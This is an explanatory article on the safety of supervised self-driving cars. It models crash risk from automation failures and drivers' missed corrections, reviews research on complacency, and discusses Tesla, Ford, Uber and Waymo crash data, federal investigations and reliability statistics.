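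The same limit restricts how far risk can rise. If *f* falls by a factor of 100, *R* can increase only if *m* started below 1 in 100, because *m* cannot exceed 1. Someone who misses half of all failures can at most double that rate, so any update that more than halves *f* must make her safer. Risk can therefore rise over a long series of improvements only if drivers were extremely good supervisors at the start.

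All of this assumes that the supervisor adds no errors of her own. In practice she may grab the wheel when the car was handling a situation perfectly well, or switch the system off without noticing, as one of the Warwickshire drivers did. If such mistakes cause *a* crashes per mile, the total becomes

*R* = *f* × *m* + *a*

A nervous driver might add errors to *a*, though a sleeping one adds none. Those errors can keep *R* above *h* even after *f* has fallen below it. The supervisor is worth having only if the crashes she prevents, *f* × (1 − *m*), outnumber the ones she causes. In the excellent car she prevents five crashes every 10 million miles, so if she also caused five, the car would be just as safe without her.

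### The valley of degraded supervision

The idea of multiplying failures by misses comes from work on prototype cars. Companies that test these cars on public roads employ safety drivers to catch the cars' errors, and need to argue that this protects other road users. In *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Osyk (2019) say such an argument must show that the safety driver is alert enough to respond in time, that she handles the failure adequately when she responds, and that the car fails in a way people can supervise. They describe the total rate of observed failures as "including" the product of the automation's failure rate and the safety driver's rate of unsuccessful correction, so the total can also include other terms, such as the errors she adds.

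On his blog, Safe Autonomy, Koopman divides the car's development into five regions:

1. The car fails dangerously every few seconds. The supervisor should end the test, and Koopman assumes that nobody would run such a car on public roads.
2. The car fails moderately often. The supervisor expects another failure within seconds or minutes, so she stays attentive. The main risks are that she responds badly or eventually tires.
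3. The car fails infrequently. She may lose focus and respond late, or respond wrongly because she has lost track of the traffic.
4. The car fails very infrequently and detects most of its failures itself. With enough warning, even a fairly disengaged driver can cope. Koopman associates this region with Level 3 cars.
5. The car essentially never fails. The supervisor is there in case that belief turns out to be wrong.

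Koopman expects the supervisor to become steadily less dependable from the first region to the fifth. But he considers the third the most dangerous, because the car still fails often enough to matter and the supervisor is no longer good at catching the failures. He calls this region the "valley of degraded supervision", though it would be a hill on a graph of the crash rate *R*. The good car in the table is in the third region, and the excellent car is in the fourth or fifth. The crude car is near the end of the second region where failures are rarer, because 100 miles is more than an hour and a half of highway driving.

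Koopman drew two hypothetical curves through these regions, one for a car that is harder to supervise and one for a car that is easier. On the first curve, the test car is for a stretch less safe than an ordinary car with a human driver. He argues that a safe test programme needs the car that is easier to supervise. The curves show that such a stretch could exist and that good supervision could avoid it, but they contain no measurements of *f* or *m*.

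When a prototype improves from failing every hour to failing every month, a manager at a testing company might relax the rules for safety drivers, for instance by letting one person do the work of two. Koopman calls that reasoning dangerously incorrect, because this is when the drivers need closer checks and more training. He also writes that the pattern of failures should be "appropriate" rather than low. That is sensible advice about when to test a car on public roads, but an engineer can't aim for more dangerous errors. Supervisors stay alert when they have something to respond to, and harmless mistakes may do that as well as hazardous ones. A car that often brakes a little late but almost never does anything dangerous could have both a low *f* and a low *m*. In that case the danger would come from removing the harmless mistakes before the hazardous ones.

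Owners differ from safety drivers in ways that both raise and lower *m*. A safety driver has training and could lose her job. Someone may limit how long she works and watch recordings of her face. Our commuter has none of this, so she probably misses more failures in the same car. But a safety driver has to test the car where it is weak, while the commuter can take over before the junction her car always gets wrong. She can also leave the system off. If she drove the good car by hand for two-thirds of her miles and let it drive the rest, she would crash about once every 333,000 miles overall.

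Koopman and Osyk suggest, as further work, that a similar approach could be used to analyse highly capable production cars. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) uses the same product of failures and misses to argue that companies should monitor their safety drivers' attention. A driver quoted on DSHR's Blog (2026) says the danger lies in a machine that works almost perfectly, and an Electrek writer who uses Full Self-Driving every day makes much the same point. Neither says how often such a machine fails. The good car and the excellent car would both seem almost perfect to their owners, yet one crashes ten times as often as the other.

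### How *m* changes as cars improve

To show that the valley exists, researchers would need to measure *m* in cars with different failure rates, but they have mostly measured related things. In experiments on complacency, drivers whose system failed less often coped worse when it did fail, which suggests that *m* rises as failures become rarer. But these experiments compared only a few levels of reliability, so they can't show whether the miss rate rose faster than the failure rate fell. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on partial automation as mixed even for simpler measures. For example, some studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road, and others did not. Glances are also only a rough substitute for *m*, because most don't coincide with a failure.

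*m* may rise even if the car stays the same. DSHR's Blog quotes an IIHS finding that drivers were more than six times as likely to look at their phone after a month of using adaptive cruise control. The system probably didn't change much in a month. If so, *m* depends on how long the driver has had the car as well as on how often the car fails, and a test in the first week of ownership would overstate how safe supervision is.

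*m* can also rise without any change in the driver. Suppose a car has 100 hazardous failures over some distance. Ninety are obvious, such as drifting slowly out of the lane, and the driver catches them all. Ten are sudden, and she misses half of those. She crashes five times, so *m* is 5 percent. Engineers then fix the obvious failures. Over the same distance, the car now fails ten times and she still misses five, so *m* rises to 50 percent even though she crashes as often as before. *R* rises only if she gets worse at catching the failures that remain.

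The largest body of evidence on how people cope when automation fails comes from outside driving, in a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by how much of the work the automation did and by how well people performed, then measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A score of +1 means that performance always improved with more automation, and −1 that it always got worse. The average was +0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down and people had to resume the task by hand. Wickens, one of the four researchers, compares this pattern to a tree that falls harder the taller it grows (*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, 2021).

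The drawbacks seemed greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. In the six experiments that made this change, the score for recovery was −0.90, although only two of them seem to have measured recovery. A car makes a similar change when it goes from warning the driver about lane markings to steering.

This evidence has little bearing on the valley, because the researchers varied how much the automation did, while the valley depends on how often it fails. After a software update, a supervised car does the same share of the driving with fewer errors. The meta-analysis gives a reason to expect *m* to jump when a driver first hands over the steering, but no reason to expect it to climb steeply afterwards. Rankings also record only which condition was better, so we can't tell from them whether *m* grew by a factor of two or two hundred. More broadly, Jamieson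 and Skraaning doubt that researchers can use experimental data to predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system, and driving in traffic surely counts as one.

### Why a 70 percent threshold does not apply to driving

Another synthesis, by Wickens and Dixon (2007), did look at reliability. It combined 35 data points from 20 studies in which people used an imperfect diagnostic aid, such as a fault alarm. People did better with more reliable aids, but when reliability was below about 0.70, they did worse than people with no aid.

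A self-driving system can be right more than 70 percent of the time and still not be useful. An experiment by Wickens and Colcombe, reported in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, shows why. Twelve student pilots kept a cursor on target with a joystick, a stand-in for flying, while they watched a small traffic display for aircraft on a collision course. An alert helped them spot these conflicts, but it was right only 75 percent of the time. In each block of 80 aircraft, it missed 10 conflicts and raised 10 false alarms.

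When that alert stayed silent during a conflict, the pilot could still see the other aircraft on the display and judge for herself. The alert only gave advice, whereas a self-driving car acts by itself. If it steers towards a barrier, the driver has to notice and correct it, perhaps with two seconds left.

Reliability also means something different for a list of separate judgements than it does for driving, which isn't divided up that way. More than half of the aircraft in the experiment were real conflicts, so a pilot dealt with dozens in a quarter of an hour. If we count each second of driving as one judgement, a car that is right 70 percent of the time makes 18 errors a minute. At 60 miles per hour, the good car in the table drives for 600,000 seconds between hazardous failures. That makes it more than 99.999 percent reliable, but by the invented figures it is still worse than no automation.

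Even alarms with the same overall reliability can affect performance differently. In a second experiment, Wickens and Colcombe changed the alert so that it missed 4 conflicts and raised 16 false alarms. It was still right three times in four, but pilots judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the joystick task. A car can similarly fail to brake for a truck or brake for nothing, and a driver would adapt to each error differently.

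The relationship Wickens and Dixon found also has a different shape from the valley. As an aid improves, it goes from harmful to helpful once, whereas the supervised car in the three-car example starts out safer than a human driver, becomes more dangerous, and then becomes safer again.

### Data that could settle it

A crash rate alone can't reveal the valley, because it gives only the product of *f* and *m*. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) reports an estimate of one crash every 57,000 miles for Tesla's robotaxis in Austin. A supervised fleet could have that crash rate if it had a hazardous failure every 57,000 miles and its supervisors missed all of them, or if it had one every 570 miles and they missed 1 in 100. Better software would help in the first case, but it might make no difference in the second if the supervisors relaxed.

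To separate the two, a carmaker would have to count the hazardous failures that drivers corrected as well as those that ended in a crash. The miss probability is then

*m* = crashes / (crashes + corrected failures)

For the good car, that is 50 / (50 + 950), or 1 in 20. The number of times drivers take over can't be used as the number of corrected failures, because many takeovers are unnecessary and takeovers become rarer if drivers stop noticing errors. To count corrected failures, someone would have to work out what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over each time, probably by replaying the sensor recordings in a simulator.

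The carmaker would then need these counts for several versions of the software on the same kinds of road. Otherwise, a better system could look worse because owners trusted it enough to use it in city traffic. The cleanest method would be to send an update to a randomly chosen half of the owners and leave the rest on the old version for enough months for habits to change. A fivefold rise in crashes, as between the crude and the good car, would be obvious after 10 million miles in each group. A rise from 50 crashes to 60 over that distance could easily be chance, and it would take around 100 million miles per group to be reasonably sure that a 20% rise was real.

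Carmakers hold most of this information, and the public record has large gaps. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla blacks out the descriptions of all its driver-assistance crashes in the federal data, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota black out almost none. Without a description, outsiders can't tell whether the automation made an error or another driver ran a red light. The data for recent months are also incomplete, and one new release added 139 crashes to the count for May. According to a letter from Senator Markey's office, a severe crash can destroy the equipment that a Tesla uses to report it, in which case the company's automatic system receives nothing. Those crashes, which matter most, would be missing from *R* and from *m*.

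Evidence of a valley would not show whether it was deep enough to make supervising worse than driving. To find out, researchers would need the crash rate of the same owners driving by hand on the same roads, since people who buy these cars may be safer or more reckless than the average driver used for *h*.

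## What crash records show about supervised systems

Public crash records rarely show how the same owners fare on the same roads with the system on and off. The biggest difficulty is that drivers use supervised automation mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) notes that in 2021 interstates carried 26 percent of the miles Americans drove but had only 10 percent of the crashes. Other roads therefore had about 3.2 times as many crashes per mile. If drivers used a system only on interstates, it would seem to make their cars about three times as safe even if it had no effect on safety.

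A fair comparison has to match several other things as well:

- Weather, light and road layout. Cars run off the road more often in the dark, and drivers use these systems less on curves.
- Drivers. People who buy these systems may not be typical.
- The age and equipment of the car. Automatic emergency braking works whether or not the car is steering itself, and it roughly halves rear-end crashes. A new car may have both systems, and supervised automation can then get the credit for crashes that the emergency braking prevented.
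- The definition of a crash, including which crashes count as the system's.

A driver may grab the wheel a second before impact, turning the system off. Anyone counting crashes by whether the system was on at impact would then wrongly attribute the crash to manual driving. Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report serious crashes if a Level 2 system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. In one of its Tesla investigations, it uses 15 seconds instead.

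### Tesla's mileage comparison

Tesla reports fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot on than with only the car's active safety features, such as emergency braking. Comparing Teslas with Teslas removes some of the differences in age and equipment, but the two groups of miles are still driven on different mixes of roads. Goodall, whose 2024 analysis Cicchino summarises, adjusted the rates for the amount of freeway driving and found a smaller gap than Tesla had reported.

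Even on the same road, miles driven with the system on are probably easier than those driven manually. Many of the Tesla owners whom Nordhoff and De Winter interviewed took over before a difficult manoeuvre, and any crash during that manoeuvre would count as a manual-driving crash. Taking over may be sensible, but it makes the comparison overstate the system's safety.

A comparison between Teslas and the national average is weaker still, because the average includes old cars without emergency braking.

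Better figures may come from NHTSA. On 2 July, the agency told Tesla to provide its monthly mileage since July 2024, split by model and driving mode, including Full Self-Driving (FSD), Autopilot and manual driving (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). With matching crash counts, NHTSA could calculate a crash rate for each mode. But it did not ask for mileage by road type, so it would still need another way to make Goodall's correction.

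### Cars sold with and without the system

IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), avoid some of these problems by comparing cars that have supervised automation with similar cars that don't. They count all of an equipped car's crashes, whether or not the system was on, so it doesn't matter if the driver takes over just before impact. The drawback is that the comparison also includes all the miles the owner drove by hand.

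IIHS (2024) summarises HLDI research on insurance claims for Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and for BMW and Mini cars from 2013 to 2017. For the Rogue, claims for damage to other people's vehicles and property were 8 percent lower with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Adding adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's supervised system, brought no further reduction. For the BMWs and Minis, the same claims were 13 percent lower with collision warning and emergency braking, and 25 percent lower if the car also had adaptive cruise control. Adding Driving Assistant Plus, BMW's supervised system, brought no significant further reduction.

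Cicchino found that the change from 13 to 25 percent could be due to adaptive cruise control or to better emergency braking. BMWs with adaptive cruise control also had a version of emergency braking that combined a camera with radar and worked at higher speeds, and the claims data can't separate the effects of the two systems.

Insurance claims also include many car-park dents, which supervised automation could hardly affect. Cicchino, a researcher at IIHS, therefore looked at police-reported crashes of the same models in 17 states between 2013 and 2022. She counted only the types of crash that the systems might prevent: those in which the studied car rear-ended another or unintentionally left its lane. She estimated mileage from odometer readings and adjusted for the state, the model year, and the driver's age and sex.

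On highways, Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 62 percent fewer rear-end crashes per mile than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features. Emergency braking and collision warning accounted for most of this reduction, since Rogues with only those features had 49 percent fewer such crashes. To isolate the supervised system's effect, Cicchino compared Rogues that had it with Rogues that had only the matching crash-avoidance features. She then repeated the comparison on slow roads, where drivers rarely use the system and its steering works only behind another vehicle.

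| Crash rate of Rogues with ProPILOT Assist, against crash avoidance alone | Highways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end crashes | 26% lower | 43% lower |
| Lane-departure crashes | 25% lower | 31% lower |

Something about these cars or their owners other than the system probably caused the reduction. If the system had caused it, the difference should have been large on highways and close to zero on slow roads, but it was at least as large on the slow roads. Headlights may be part of the explanation. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good ones, and their advantage in lane-departure crashes was greatest after dark, at 43 percent on highways. But in other IIHS research, better headlights reduced single-vehicle crashes at night by only about 15 percent, so they are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Drivers who chose the optional system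 may also have been more careful.

BMWs with Driving Assistant Plus had 11 percent fewer lane-departure crashes on highways than BMWs with lane-departure prevention alone, a difference that could easily be chance. Cicchino concluded that there was no convincing evidence that supervised automation prevents crashes. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, called it "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats".

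That comparison goes a little too far. Power windows don't tempt anyone to stop watching the road, and the study could have missed a large effect in either direction. The 95 percent confidence interval for the BMWs runs from 32 percent fewer lane-departure crashes to 17 percent more. If owners had the system on for a quarter of their highway miles and were otherwise average, the data are compatible with the system raising their rate of these crashes by 68 percent while it was on, which would raise their overall rate by 17 percent. The data are also compatible with the system preventing every such crash while it was on, which would lower the overall rate by only 25 percent.

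A quarter is a reasonable guess, though nobody recorded how much these owners used the system. In a field test of Volvo's system that Cicchino cites, drivers had it on for an average of 8 to 20 percent of their highway miles, depending on the version. General Motors owners who used Super Cruise had it on for an average of 40 percent of the miles where it was available, but it was never used in more than a quarter of the equipped cars.

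Any effect on the national crash total would be small. Cicchino found that only 6 percent of police-reported crashes in the United States in 2021 were rear-end or unintentional lane-departure crashes on interstates. If drivers used a perfect system for half of their interstate miles, it would prevent at most about 3 percent of all crashes, and emergency braking would already have prevented some of these. Harm could also be hard to see in the national total. If a system doubled the rate of every kind of interstate crash while it was on, and drivers used it for half of their interstate miles, the total would rise by only about 5 percent.

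Leslie and colleagues, whom Cicchino cites, found no meaningful difference in highway crash risk between General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise. LeBlanc and colleagues, however, found that Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with Super Cruise on than when they drove by hand in similar conditions. This could mean that the car keeps a safer distance, or that drivers switch the system off when they see a hazard ahead.

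The BMW and Nissan systems are also old. They required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, and both companies have since replaced them. Newer systems may make fewer errors, but they may also let drivers take their hands off the wheel and give them less reason to pay attention, so they could be safer or more dangerous than the old results suggest.

### Defect investigations of Tesla

NHTSA's defect investigators look for whether something is wrong with a car, a narrower question than whether the car is safer overall. They start with a preliminary evaluation, often after complaints or crash reports. As Land Line explains in *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, the agency moves to an engineering analysis if it finds evidence that the problem may be real and significant. It can then close the case or seek a recall. A system could reduce crashes overall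 and still have a defect that justifies a recall.

The Autopilot investigation began in 2021, after Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all it had on American roads, to do more to keep drivers attentive while using Autopilot. The recall therefore aimed to reduce the supervisor's misses (*m* in the earlier model) more than the car's errors. NHTSA closed the original investigation in April 2024 and opened another into whether the recall had worked.

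In October 2024, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into how Full Self-Driving performs when its cameras can't see well, after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. Tesla had installed software that was supposed to detect when visibility was too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, this software either did not detect the problem or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. In some of these crashes, the car had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

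By March 2026, NHTSA had linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal, and had upgraded its investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars. Tesla had begun work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also planned to examine six more recent incidents, and it suspected that Tesla had underreported crashes because of gaps in its data.

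These look like silent failures. A driver can see the glare or fog, but she can't see what the cameras have missed, and if the car keeps driving smoothly, she may conclude that it can handle the conditions. In its July letter, NHTSA similarly raised the possibility that drivers in the nine crashes did not know that conditions had impaired the system or that they needed to step in.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened a third investigation, into traffic violations by about 2.9 million cars with Full Self-Driving. It began with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to a Xinhua report reprinted in Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). Some cars had driven through red lights or changed lanes into oncoming traffic. In six crashes, a Tesla entered an intersection on red and hit another vehicle. Tesla had not commented when Xinhua published its report, but it had updated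 the software that week.

An attentive driver can see a red light as well as the car can, and she has a chance to brake when the car doesn't. In the six crashes, therefore, the car probably made an error that its driver didn't correct. But NHTSA's reports come from crashes and complaints, so they don't show how often drivers braked in time.

Both Full Self-Driving investigations appear to be still open. NHTSA was still demanding documents in the visibility case in July, and Reuters described both as probes in a September 2026 report, published by Claims Journal as *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). The report covered a letter from Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, asking the transportation secretary to act on the misuse of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. He cited 43 videos, found by NBC News, that appeared to show people asleep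 in the driver's seat of moving Teslas. Seventeen of the videos dated from 2026.

The videos show that some people do this, but not how many, because most sleeping drivers are never filmed and a few of the videos may be staged. A month after the letter, a Tesla drove through cones and flares into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, the driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. The police had not confirmed from the car's data that the system was on.

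### Two Ford crashes

The NTSB investigates selected crashes in far more depth than NHTSA's crash reports allow, but it can only recommend changes. Its *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. In February 2024, a Mustang Mach-E travelling at about 75 mph hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane of an interstate in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone when it hit one of two stopped cars. The drivers of both stopped cars died. Both crashes happened in the dark, and neither the Ford drivers nor their cars braked or steered before impact.

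In both Ford crashes, as in Volvo's test-track experiment, a car ahead swerved around the obstacle moments before the crash. The drivers who crashed on Volvo's track were looking at the obstacle, but the NTSB concluded that both Ford drivers were distracted, probably by the navigation screen in San Antonio and a phone in Philadelphia.

Ford had also designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 miles per hour. At high speed, the sensors have to identify objects from far away and may mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car. Braking hard for no reason could cause a rear-end crash. Yet drivers could use BlueCruise hands-free at up to 80 miles per hour, and the owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph limit. Emergency braking was a separate system, but Ford told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect the current generation of that system to respond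 to a stationary vehicle in conditions like these.

A driver could therefore watch her car slow smoothly behind moving traffic for months and assume that it would also slow for a stopped car, and nothing she had seen would contradict her. Koopman's point about learning each capability separately applies here, but this driver has had no chance to learn how her car responds to stopped ones.

The driver in Philadelphia switched to hands-free mode 86 seconds before the crash. The car warned her to look at the road 26 seconds before impact, recorded her eyes as back on the road three seconds later, and gave no further warning. She had also been drinking. A hospital test three and a half hours later found 0.126 grams of alcohol per decilitre of serum, and a separate blood test detected cannabis.

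In both cases, the NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause and linked it to overreliance on the automation. It also listed other contributing factors, including that Ford's system couldn't detect the Honda in San Antonio and that BlueCruise permitted speeding in Philadelphia. Recorded data showed the speed and the lack of braking, but the NTSB had to infer overreliance from the drivers' behavior. It also couldn't establish what would have happened without BlueCruise. A drunk driver speeding through a work zone might have hit the same car with her hands on the wheel, or might have paid more attention because she had to steer.

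The NTSB asked Ford to improve its driver monitoring, keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and limit speeding. Ford promised to take the recommendations "under serious consideration", according to Shepardson of Reuters. NHTSA said it had three BlueCruise investigations pending.

The investigation also showed how little carmakers know about their own crashes. Ford filed 35 reports of Level 2 crashes with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2025, three of them fatal. It learned of 16 from drivers or their representatives, one from an NTSB inquiry and another from searching social media. Its cars did not automatically alert the company when an airbag went off. A carmaker with better data links will report more crashes even if its cars are no more dangerous, so the totals of two companies are very weak evidence of which has the safer system.

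### How investigators establish the cause

In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The trained operator behind the wheel told investigators that she had been monitoring the system's display and had not been using her phones. But records from a streaming service showed that a television programme had been playing on one of them, and video from inside the car showed her looking down repeatedly.

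The car's data showed that its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. In its 2019 report, the NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. Either the software or the operator could fairly be blamed, since the death required both to fail. The case shows that training and a paid duty to watch don't guarantee attention.

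In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. Fortune (2026) reports that the driver told police Full Self-Driving was on. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) confirms that he had engaged the system, but data from the car showed that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was going faster than 70 miles per hour on a street with a limit of 30.

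Tesla had given much the same account four days after the crash, according to Covering Katy News, and prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July. The company had an interest in clearing its software, so the NTSB's independent confirmation matters. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it has not determined a probable cause. The data show how far the driver pressed the pedal, but not why. He may have mistaken it for the brake, meant to accelerate, or been confused about what the car was doing.

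If the NTSB's account holds, the death in Katy belongs with the errors that supervisors add (the term *a* in the earlier model), not with the car's mistakes that drivers fail to catch. But the car was in self-driving mode at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash, so the crash would normally appear in NHTSA's records alongside those in which the software failed. A count of crashes with the system "engaged" therefore includes both kinds.

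### Benefit, harm and missing mileage

The same caution applies to counts of deaths. Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home* reports about two dozen deaths in crashes that NHTSA selected for special investigation because it suspected that systems such as Autopilot were in use. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* described three more fatal crashes in which the system was reportedly engaged.

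At the American death rate for 2025, ordinary drivers would have about two dozen deaths in 2.2 billion miles. The toll would be alarming if people had used these systems for far fewer miles than that. It might seem reassuring if they had used them for far more, but only if NHTSA had counted nearly every death and the miles were on comparable roads. Neither is a safe assumption, since NHTSA investigates only some crashes this way and drivers use the systems mostly on highways.

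Crash records establish that supervision sometimes fails and that people die as a result. The NTSB's investigations are the best evidence for this because they document both what the car failed to do and what the driver was doing instead of supervising. The conclusion that Ford should have told drivers about the 65 mph limit does not depend on a mileage figure.

Crash records don't establish that supervised systems make driving safer overall. Tesla's comparison doesn't adequately account for where people use Autopilot, and the most careful study of other makers' systems found an apparent benefit in the one place where the system could hardly have caused it. Selling supervised automation as a safety feature therefore claims more than the evidence supports. Automatic emergency braking has a far better record, and drivers can have it while still steering themselves.

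Crash records also have not shown that the supervised systems now on the road are more dangerous overall than driving yourself. A very large increase in danger would probably have shown up in the BMW and Nissan data, at least among owners who used the systems often. A moderate increase could have gone unnoticed, particularly in newer hands-free cars, which those studies did not cover.

The NTSB has recommended that NHTSA require new cars with supervised automation to record whether the system was on and what warnings it gave, and to notify the manufacturer automatically after a serious crash. That would give researchers a more reliable count of crashes. To calculate a crash rate, they would also need to know how many miles people drive with the system on, and on which roads.

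## How reliable a system must be before the driver can look away

A carmaker with a trustworthy estimate of its system's crash rate would still have to decide whether the rate was low enough for drivers to stop watching the road. Companies and owners often describe reliability as a percentage, which is meaningless unless they also say what it is a percentage of and what counts as a failure.

### Failures per mile, per trip and per year

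A system that is "99 percent reliable" fails once in a hundred tries, but a try could be a decision, a mile or a trip. If the car fails dangerously in one mile out of a hundred, a ten-mile trip has about a one-in-ten chance of a dangerous failure. If it fails dangerously on one trip in a hundred, the risk is about ten times lower. If it makes one decision a second and gets 99 percent of them right, it makes a mistake every 100 seconds on average.

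The human baseline of one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles equals one per 50,000 ten-mile trips, or 99.998 percent reliability per trip. The last column of the table is for someone who makes 500 such trips a year, roughly two every working day.

| Hazardous failures | Reliability per mile | Reliability per ten-mile trip | How often the driver meets one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100 miles | 99% | about 90% | 50 times a year |
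| 1 per 1,000 miles | 99.9% | 99% | 5 times a year |
| 1 per 10,000 miles | 99.99% | 99.9% | every 2 years |
| 1 per 100,000 miles | 99.999% | 99.99% | every 20 years |
| 1 per 500,000 miles | 99.9998% | 99.998% | every 100 years |

If a car completes 99.9 percent of trips without a hazardous failure, an owner who slept through her daily commute would crash about every two years.

What counts as a failure matters as much as the unit. Waymo's cars were in 797 reported crashes in six months, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). But driverless operators have to report many bumps that an ordinary driver would never mention. Waymo estimates that 41 percent of its collisions with vehicles or objects changed neither vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mile per hour. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)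 describes a review of 736 crashes of automated cars from several companies, in which researchers judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 percent to the police. Comparing all 736 with police records of human crashes would make the automated cars' crash rate look more than four times as high as it should.

A robotaxi company counts how often its own cars crash, so the fair national comparison is the average vehicle's rate of one police-reported crash every 300,000 miles. The national figure of one crash every 500,000 miles counts each crash once, even if it involves several vehicles.

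### Three conditions for release

A driver can safely and lawfully stop watching when all of these are true:

1. With nobody watching, hazardous failures are no more frequent than some accepted standard.
2. The car detects the end of its competence early enough to hand over or stop safely.
3. Someone other than the driver answers for the car's errors.

The third condition is legal, and better software can't meet it. If our commuter would be legally responsible for a crash, she has good reason to keep watching even in a car that drives better than she does.

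How early the car must act depends on who or what takes over when the system can't continue. If the driver is reading, the car may have to warn her about ten seconds ahead, judging by experiments on drivers taking back control. If she is asleep or in the back seat, the car has to bring itself to a safe stop.

Because a car can stop or ask for help when it detects a problem, the rate of failures it doesn't detect matters more than its overall success rate. Suppose a cautious car meets a situation it can't handle every 100 miles, but detects all but one in 10,000 of these and stops safely. With nobody watching, it crashes once every million miles. A second car meets such a situation only every 50,000 miles but never detects it, so it crashes every 50,000 miles. The cautious car succeeds on only 99 percent of its miles, compared with 99.998 percent for the second car, but it crashes one-twentieth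 as often. In general, if a car meets situations it can't handle *c* times per mile and fails to detect a share *u* of them in time, it crashes *c* × *u* times per mile with nobody watching, so engineers can make it safer by lowering either number.

The cautious car would be irritating, since it would stop on about one in every ten trips of ten miles. Stopping also carries some risk, because another driver may hit a car that has halted in a traffic lane. Waymo says its crash figures include such collisions.

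Waymo reduces the nuisance with *remote assistance*, which lets a car contact a human agent for more information when it detects a confusing situation. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that robotaxi companies had moved the person out of sight rather than really removing them, though he said he didn't know the specifics of Waymo's system. Waymo cites an outside audit that found its cars are autonomous by industry standards. Either way, the passenger can sleep. But the crash record reflects the car and its remote staff together, so it doesn't show how safe the same software would be in a private car without that support.

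A company can also identify a limit that its cars do not detect. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handled construction sites, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Data*. Federal records showed no Waymo incidents in Phoenix related to freeway construction, so the company narrowed its operating domain before a crash there. By contrast, the Teslas that crashed in glare and fog did not meet the second condition in those situations, however many miles they had driven without trouble elsewhere.

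### What a thousand good trips can show

An owner who has made a thousand trips without a hazardous failure may feel that she has tested her car thoroughly. Statisticians have a simple way to work out how much she has learned. If the chance of a failure on each trip is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trips in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. She can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any *p* that would give her less than a 5 percent chance of such a good run. Solving for the limit gives roughly

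*p* = 3 / *n*

After 1,000 trips without a failure, a driver can conclude only that the system's failure rate is probably below 1 in 333 trips. This estimate comes from the *rule of three*, which divides three by the number of trips without a failure. To match the human baseline, the rate has to be 1 in 50,000. Showing that would take 150,000 trips without a failure, or 300 years at 500 trips a year.

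A self-driving car could easily be dangerous even if its owner has taken a thousand ten-mile trips without a hazardous failure. If the car has one such failure every 10,000 miles on average, the chance of having none in those trips is about 37 percent. Out of a million owners who each took that many trips over two years, about 370,000 would have a spotless record, and many of them would sincerely tell their friends that the car never makes a mistake. It would still be unsafe for any of them to nap while it drives.

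The rule also assumes that every trip is a fair test of the same car. A trip doesn't count as clean if the owner corrected a dangerous error, and last year's trips count for little if the software has changed since. In an email quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Lorenzo Strigini points out that this kind of inference requires the system and the way people use it to stay the same. An owner who has driven only on quiet highways, for example, has learned little about how the car handles city streets.

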